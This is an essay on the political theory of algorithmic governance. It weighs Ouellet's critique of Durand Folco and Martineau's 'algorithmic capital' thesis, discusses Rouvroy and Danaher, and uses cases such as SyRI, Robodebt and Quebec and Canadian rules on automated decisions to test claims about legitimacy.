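Martineau and Durand Folco (2023), in *Les quatre moments du travail à l'ère du capital algorithmique*, call the algorithm the structuring principle of a new "regime of accumulation", meaning the way companies in a given period make profits and reinvest them. This regime builds on financialised neoliberalism, rearranges it and goes beyond it. As evidence, they point out that algorithms increasingly assign digital work and determine how people do it, and that companies compete over algorithms and earn revenue from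 them. Algorithms also mediate how people interact with friends and get news, and police forces, hospitals and schools have adopted them.

They put labour at the centre of this account, and fault Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism for leaving it out. An AI system depends on the engineer who designs it, but also on miners in Congo, assembly workers in Shenzhen and people who label images at home. They report that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such small tasks, earn a median income of under two dollars an hour.

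In *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, Berthier (2024) interviewed Martineau and Durand Folco about the break with neoliberalism. Martineau cited a change in investment flows after the crisis and technology companies overtaking oil companies and banks in profitability and stock-market value. Durand Folco added that algorithmic capitalism sometimes conflicts with neoliberal thinking, so criticism of neoliberalism is still useful but no longer enough.

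### Ouellet's reply

Ouellet first objects that they have no critical theory of technology. They write that the problem is the capitalist relation surrounding AI and not AI "in itself". He takes this to mean that the technology is neutral, whereas he thinks capitalist aims shaped its design. He also defends the historian Lewis Mumford, whom they class as a technological determinist. Mumford held that the first great machine was a social one, the organised labour that built the pyramids with very simple tools, and that a society had to imagine itself as a machine before it built mechanical ones.

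The charge of neutrality is only partly fair. Durand Folco told Berthier that AI systems are not neutral, because they learn from data that record past injustice. He also wants to shrink the digital sector, a policy he and Martineau call "technosobriety". They differ from Ouellet in believing that a society after capitalism would still need some AI, under democratic control.

In a passage that Ouellet quotes, they charge in turn that sweeping philosophies of technology tend to overlook the conflicts, resistance and chances of emancipation within technical and economic development. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike supports this charge, since the writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. In Freitag's terms, they used power, in the form of a negotiated common norm, to limit control. A theory that describes only the replacement of norms by control can't easily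 explain such a victory. Ouellet answers by asking whether further technical and economic growth can emancipate anyone, given the ecological damage. That is a serious question, but it doesn't explain who wins particular conflicts, or why.

In Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme, the sociologist Philippe de Grosbois also warned that critics who describe an all-powerful technology ruling over helpless individuals may end up repeating the industry's sales pitch. His evidence that AI is "mediocre" includes a London police system, reported on in 2018, in which only 2 of 104 facial-recognition alerts were correct, and tests by the French railways between 2017 and 2021, in which only 9 of 19 video-surveillance programs performed above 50%. These figures are weak evidence about current systems, but his warning doesn't depend on them, since people can also resist technology that works.

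Ouellet's second complaint is that Durand Folco and Martineau mistake an old development for a new one. Companies have long made money from "intangible assets" such as patents and brands, and he treats data as the latest kind. A series of political decisions prepared the way, including the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities patent publicly funded research. By his figures, intangibles now make up 95% of the value of the five biggest technology companies. He also cites economists of the French "regulation" school, which studies how institutions stabilise capitalism. They found that platforms grew within the finance-led economy and intensified its existing tendencies.

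This is his best evidence, and it weakens the claim of a clean break. Some of his other points do not weaken it. He objects that algorithms have existed since the ninth century, but his opponents are dating the start of a stage of capitalism, not the invention of algorithms. He also treats excitement about AI as a story that keeps investors hopeful, but investors told such stories about railways in the 1840s, and railways still transformed the economy.

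Finally, Ouellet accuses them of reducing politics to economics. They describe neoliberalism as a doctrine of free trade, privatisation and deregulation. He considers these to be its slogans and thinks its core is Hayek's theory of society. By that definition, algorithmic governance puts neoliberalism into practice. He adds that they worry about individual autonomy but neglect language, law and a society's capacity to shape itself.

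Their other statements fit this description badly. Durand Folco told Berthier that a living democracy needs shared meanings, and Martineau asked whether anyone democratically controls which behaviour counts as desirable. The publisher of the English edition of Durand Folco and Martineau's *Algorithmic Capital* presents algorithmic capital as a form of social power and a relation to nature as well as a way of making profits. They lack a theory of institutions as developed as Freitag's, but they haven't ignored the problem.

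### Rouvroy's answer

Rouvroy (2016), in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, had already asked what was completely new in algorithmic governmentality compared with capitalism and neoliberalism. She offered only "preliminary, temporary and definitively uncertain intuitions", and concluded that algorithmic governmentality radicalises both and protects them, like an immune system, from whatever might interrupt them. Births, deaths, exhausted resources and people who refuse to do what they could do can all disrupt an economic system, but a system that deals only with data can ignore them.

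This brings Rouvroy close to Ouellet, but she also describes a real break from neoliberalism. Neoliberals such as the economist Gary Becker pictured people as investors in their own "human capital", who study or move house because they expect a return. She argues that algorithmic governmentality no longer addresses such people, but breaks them into data and sets them competing without any standard of merit, need or fairness. Ouellet sees less of a change because, on his reading, neoliberals already thought of the individual as an information processor. On this point Rouvroy is closer to Durand Folco and Martineau, who argue that a new "datafied subject" has replaced the neoliberal one.

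### What would separate the two readings

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Both sides agree that algorithmic power grew out of neoliberalism, but Ouellet defines neoliberalism so broadly that almost any later development will look like a continuation of it. Some evidence could still favour one side.

How the companies use their profits would be more informative here than their stock-market values. Those values record what investors expect to earn, and a rise in expected earnings fits Ouellet's account of financial capitalism as well as his opponents' new regime. Financialised corporations pay out large sums through dividends and share buybacks, and leave much of the production to subcontractors. If the technology companies mostly do the same, that supports Ouellet's reading. If competition over algorithms forces them to put their profits into data, chips and data centres even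 when shareholders would prefer the cash, that strengthens the case for a new regime.

Another test is whether the systems still rely on people calculating their own advantage. In the interview, Martineau gives the example of an insurer that monitors driving and charges careful drivers less. This example supports Ouellet, because a discount is an ordinary incentive for a self-interested customer. But a welfare office that stops a payment because of a hidden fraud score doesn't depend on the claimant's calculations. If such decisions became the norm, the break Rouvroy describes would be hard to deny.

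Comparing countries would also help test Ouellet's claim that algorithmic governance realises neoliberalism. If he is right, it should have gone furthest where governments embraced neoliberal policies, as in Britain or Chile. Yet police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used one of the most intrusive systems known, which flags people for investigation based on their phone use, travel and electricity consumption. The Chinese state kept control of the largest banks and much of heavy industry. Ouellet could answer that China is still capitalist, but that would link algorithmic governance to capitalism in general, not to neoliberalism.

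## What the argument implies for the legitimacy of governing through AI

Ouellet's political objection to algorithmic governance is that people live under norms they had no chance to debate. This objection is the same whether algorithmic governance began with the platforms or with the Cold War. He never sets it out as a formal argument about legitimacy, meaning a rule's rightful claim to obedience. His texts contain the main premises but leave out some steps the full argument needs.

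1. In a modern society, common norms draw their legitimacy from public debate and take the form of law. Ouellet states this, as an ideal type.
2. A norm is legitimate only if the people who must live under it could debate it and can change it. This is stronger than anything Ouellet states, but the argument needs it.
3. Algorithmic governance infers norms from recorded behaviour and applies them directly, so nobody debates them. Ouellet states this.
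4. Such norms are therefore not legitimate. Ouellet implies this without stating it.
5. Accuracy and fairness are qualities of a system's results, and don't give anyone a say in its norms. Ouellet doesn't state this.
6. So a more accurate or fairer system is no more legitimate. Ouellet doesn't state this either.

Suppose a man buys a radar gun and starts fining drivers on his street. He measures every speed correctly and treats everyone alike, but the drivers owe him nothing because nobody gave him the authority to fine them.

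A police officer with the same radar gun does have that authority, even though drivers never debated which equipment she should use. Parliaments delegate decisions all the time, for example to agencies that set thousands of limits on chemicals in food. A parliament could likewise authorise a welfare office to use risk scores. Step 2 has to allow for this, so step 4 holds only where no accountable body authorised the system, or where the body that did couldn't know what norms the system would apply.

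Some philosophers would reject step 2 and judge institutions by their results. If a program allocates donated kidneys so that more patients survive, they might say it needs no further justification. But someone first has to decide whether to maximise years of life, which favours the young, or to give everyone an equal chance. Fairness involves similar choices. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score generally can't both mean the same risk in each group and be wrong equally often against members of each. Engineers can satisfy either standard, but the choice between them is political, which is good support for step 5.

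### Why the usual remedies don't satisfy him

Ouellet calls transparency and privacy rules necessary, but he associates them with a liberal critique aimed at a "good capitalism" that respects consumers' choices. If a supermarket published the formula behind its personalised discounts, customers would know why they paid different prices, but the supermarket would still decide what the formula was for. Ouellet's account of this limit is fair, but the debate he wants depends on transparency, because people can't debate a norm they don't know about.

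Ouellet is much harsher about ethics charters. The best known in Quebec is the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a list of ten principles that came out of the Université de Montréal in 2018. He groups it with newspaper supplements on AI that universities paid for, and calls the whole effort a gigantic propaganda operation to make AI socially acceptable.

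Ouellet's 2024 review essay gives a better reason for distrusting such charters. He takes it from the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who thought constant talk of ethics hid a deeper crisis, the loss of the shared meanings that let a society act politically on its own institutions. For example, a hospital's ethics committee may spend months debating whether a program for ranking patients is responsible, while nobody asks whether the region should hire more nurses instead. Ouellet makes this criticism of Durand Folco and Martineau, who propose their own "critical virtue ethics."

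The charge of propaganda is too sweeping. The declaration's organisers consulted hundreds of people, and one of its principles calls for democratic debate and control over AI systems. The declaration's real weakness is that nobody can enforce it. Official work on ethics does not always avoid politics, either. In March 2026, Quebec's advisory Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie adopted *Les risques éthiques des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle pour l'intégrité électorale*, an opinion on the dangers of AI for elections and public debate.

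Some socialists propose automated planning. They argue that Lange's planned economy failed in theory only because nobody in the 1940s could process enough information, and that companies such as Walmart have now solved the problem. A socialist government would take over these companies' systems and steer the economy by democratic feedback instead of prices. Ouellet objects, as he does to Durand Folco and Martineau, that this treats technology as neutral. He also sees in it the old Marxist belief that unlimited growth of productive capacity leads to socialism by itself.

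The legitimacy argument also gives Ouellet an objection to planning systems that learn from purchases. Such a system would send more sugary drinks to a town that buys a lot of them, even though the residents might have decided otherwise if they had discussed their children's health. But an assembly could set the goals first, and planners could use the software only to work out deliveries. Ouellet's point about neutrality doesn't show that this is impossible.

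### Technology under common norms

Ouellet insists that none of these developments is inevitable. In one of the 2021 articles, Ouellet proposes to "re-instrumentalise" the development of communication technologies, which means making it serve common norms that a society has defined by reflecting on its aims. In 2024 Ouellet adds that each society should draw on its own concrete norms to create institutions that protect it from "technocapitalism".

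Ouellet gives almost no institutional detail. He doesn't say whether a parliament, a regulator or a citizens' assembly should set these norms, what that body could forbid, or how a small society could enforce the norms against foreign companies.

Quebec's 1962 election may be an example of what Ouellet means. The provincial government called it on whether to nationalise the private electricity companies. The government won, and Hydro-Québec took the companies over the following year. Voters had settled a question about technology by treating it as a question about what kind of society they wanted. Yet Ouellet also criticises Hydro-Québec's smart thermostats, so public ownership isn't enough for him.

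The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Ouellet's objection to automated planning. If capitalist aims are part of AI's design, a society can't simply give the same systems new instructions. He writes about redirecting the development of technology, so he may mean that societies should build different systems, though he doesn't describe any.

### Quebec's AI strategy

Ouellet's main example of the opposite course is Quebec's support for AI. The province's 2019 budget set aside C$320 million over five years for research, start-ups and an industrial cluster. Ouellet also cites the Montreal research institute IRIS, which found that the federal and provincial governments had invested up to C$639 million since 2017 in technical infrastructure, such as data centres, and C$1.6 billion in laboratories, incubators and the like. He says Ottawa announced C$950 million in 2017 for AI "superclusters",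 but that money was for five clusters, including one for ocean industries and one for plant proteins.

Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Thales invested in Montreal, and the big platform companies formed partnerships with the Université de Montréal and McGill University. Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor who ran Facebook's Montreal laboratory, said in 2017 that its purpose was fundamental research, not improving Facebook's products. Ouellet thinks researchers who say this overlook how the companies benefit. Public money trains the scientists and pays for early work, and the companies then hire the scientists and patent the most promising results. Senneville Robert's thesis on AI research in Montreal and Toronto likewise connects the field's rapid growth with changes in the ties between universities and industry.

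The history of Element AI supports Ouellet's critique. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known AI researcher in Montreal, co-founded the company in 2016, and it raised money from the Quebec government and the province's public pension fund manager. In 2020 the American company ServiceNow agreed to buy it.

Ouellet's interpretation draws on the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis (1894–1952), who wrote of "monopolies of knowledge". Innis held that whoever controls a society's main medium of communication shapes the categories in which people think. In ancient Egypt, for example, priests and scribes controlled a script that took years to learn. Ouellet argues that the platform companies are gaining a similar monopoly because they own the data and computing power that AI needs. Researchers without corporate partners fear exclusion from their own field. He concludes that Canada and Quebec are submitting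 to an American empire.

"Monopoly" describes computing power better than knowledge, since the corporate laboratories published many of their papers and programs for anyone to use. Ouellet answers that this openness served the companies by enlarging the pool of people they could hire. The federal government came to share part of his concern, and in 2024 announced C$2 billion for computing capacity in Canada. The spending may reduce dependence on American companies, but it wouldn't satisfy Ouellet, because Canadian machines can run the same kind of AI.

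Elected governments put this money in their budgets, so the strategy passed through the institutions that Ouellet defends. He objects to the role left to the public. He describes a "quadruple helix" model of innovation, in which citizens and the media join the state, universities and industry in one "ecosystem". In this model, the public helps innovation succeed but has no obvious place to ask whether it wants the innovation.

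### Has code replaced law?

Ouellet writes that under algorithmic governance "code replaces law", citing the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Lessig argued in 1999 that software regulates conduct much as law does, but he concluded from this that the public should regulate software. Court cases and government rules since then provide mixed evidence for Ouellet's claim.

In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI let authorities link records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, and apply a risk model that flagged people for fraud investigations. They used it in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the model secret, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check it. The government didn't appeal.

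The court ruled against SyRI, but parliament had authorised the system, with little debate, in legislation that didn't reveal how the model worked. Parliament had formally consented without the knowledge needed for a debate. The court also accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, which left room for a more open system of the same kind. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a wider law on data sharing that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

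Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used much simpler software. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the program averaged annual income from tax records over the whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the next six months. Her income of A$26,000 for the year averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would treat her as earning that amount while she claimed benefits, and the government would demand money back unless she could prove she hadn't been.

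From 2017, members of the review tribunal found that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal and kept using it. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis, and in 2020 it promised refunds of A$721 million. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The refunds didn't change the rules for other automated decisions. The commission recommended a new legal framework for those.

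For about four years, Robodebt's code did override the law for hundreds of thousands of people. But the program misapplied a norm that parliament had enacted, whereas the systems in Ouellet's account infer norms from data. People could eventually defeat the program by appealing to the enacted norm. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that officials can use software to escape the law, but much weaker evidence that societies no longer have common norms.

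Quebec has tried to regulate automated decisions in advance. Since September 2023, a public body has had to tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing of personal information. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's guide for public bodies, *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, people can put their case to an employee who can review the decision. If they ask, they can also learn which information the body used and the main reasons and factors behind the result, and have errors corrected.

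A student who loses a bursary can challenge the decision, which Ouellet's picture of control seems to rule out. The rule that allows this doesn't apply if a person had a real effect on the decision. If an official weighs a score before refusing the bursary, the rule may not apply, even if she usually follows the score. The rule also lets the student question only her own result, without giving the public a say in which factors the system should use.

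The federal rules cover more. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, requires departments to assess a system's impact and publish the results before using it, and to notify people before decisions. The directive applies to both partly and fully automated decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists examples such as benefit applications, entry to Canada and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The trade association IAB Canada reported a 2025 update to the directive in its *Policy Summer Reading List*. In its *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026), the Government of Canada tells departments to study the directive before they adopt AI.

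But the directive is an instruction to federal departments, not a statute, and it doesn't bind companies or provinces. A federal bill on AI in the private sector lapsed in January 2025. The directive also resembles the systems it regulates. According to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials assess each system with an online questionnaire, and the result determines which safeguards they must apply. This process is close to what Supiot calls governance by numbers. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the aims of an earlier revision as transparency, accountability, fairness and protection from harm. A department could achieve all of these without asking anyone outside the government what the system should be for.

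So code hasn't replaced law in these countries, but the law mostly regulates how officials use a system and leaves its purpose to them. One could argue that this is how it should be. In a paper for a 2023 congress of French constitutional lawyers, Aguilon asks whether algorithms threaten democracy by taking over the definition of the public interest, or only help find the means to ends the nation still defines. SyRI shows why means and ends are hard to separate. Catching fraud was a public aim, but choosing to search for it in poor neighbourhoods was also a decision about whom the state would treat as suspects.

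### The same worry from liberal premises

The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher reached a similar conclusion without any theory of society as a totality. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he used "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He argued that good results do not make public decisions legitimate unless the people affected can also understand and take part in how officials reach them, because a government owes each person reasons that she could in principle assess. Algorithms that nobody can follow therefore threaten legitimacy even if they produce good decisions.

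Danaher considered resisting such systems, which would sacrifice their benefits. He also considered accommodating them, for instance through human review or by improving people's own ability to understand. He doubted that either approach would work well.

Danaher's argument is easier to accept than Ouellet's because it makes no claims about language or the dissolution of society. If Quebec's right to an explanation worked perfectly and citizens could take part in the procedure, most of Danaher's worry would go away, but Ouellet would still object if the system treated each grievance as a separate file and the public never discussed the common rule. Danaher can also explain why a society might accept some loss of participation for a large gain, such as earlier detection of epidemics, while Ouellet offers no way of weighing the two.

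### Is the standard an idealised state?

Real states fell short of Ouellet's ideal type of modern politics. They excluded many people and ruled through statistics long before computers. Officials chose the categories for counting people and used the figures to plan taxes, conscription and public health. Women in Quebec couldn't vote in provincial elections until 1940, and most First Nations people with legal Indian status couldn't vote in federal elections until 1960, though the laws bound both groups. Much of the law that Ouellet wants to protect was therefore illegitimate by step 2 of the legitimacy argument.

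Ouellet writes that modern political institutions allowed critical distance "at least in principle". He needs this principle for immanent critique, but he doesn't claim that modern states lived up to it. He also describes modern emancipation as contradictory from the beginning, since the revolutions that freed individuals from their masters also subjected them to capital.

The campaign for women's suffrage in Quebec shows how critics can use such a principle. Thérèse Casgrain and others went back to the legislature year after year, and could point out that it claimed to represent the people but didn't let women vote. In 1939, a system that inferred the electorate from past voting records would have had no basis for including women, because they had never voted in Quebec's provincial elections.

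This answer defends the ideal as a standard for criticism, but it doesn't show that algorithms have made things worse. To show that, Ouellet would have to compare past practice with current practice. A woman who applied for public assistance in 1935 might have faced an official who judged her morals, gave no reasons and kept no record that she could see. Her granddaughter, refused assistance by an automated system in Quebec today, can demand the reasons and a review. The granddaughter may still have less influence over the rule that decides her case, but Ouellet offers no evidence about that.
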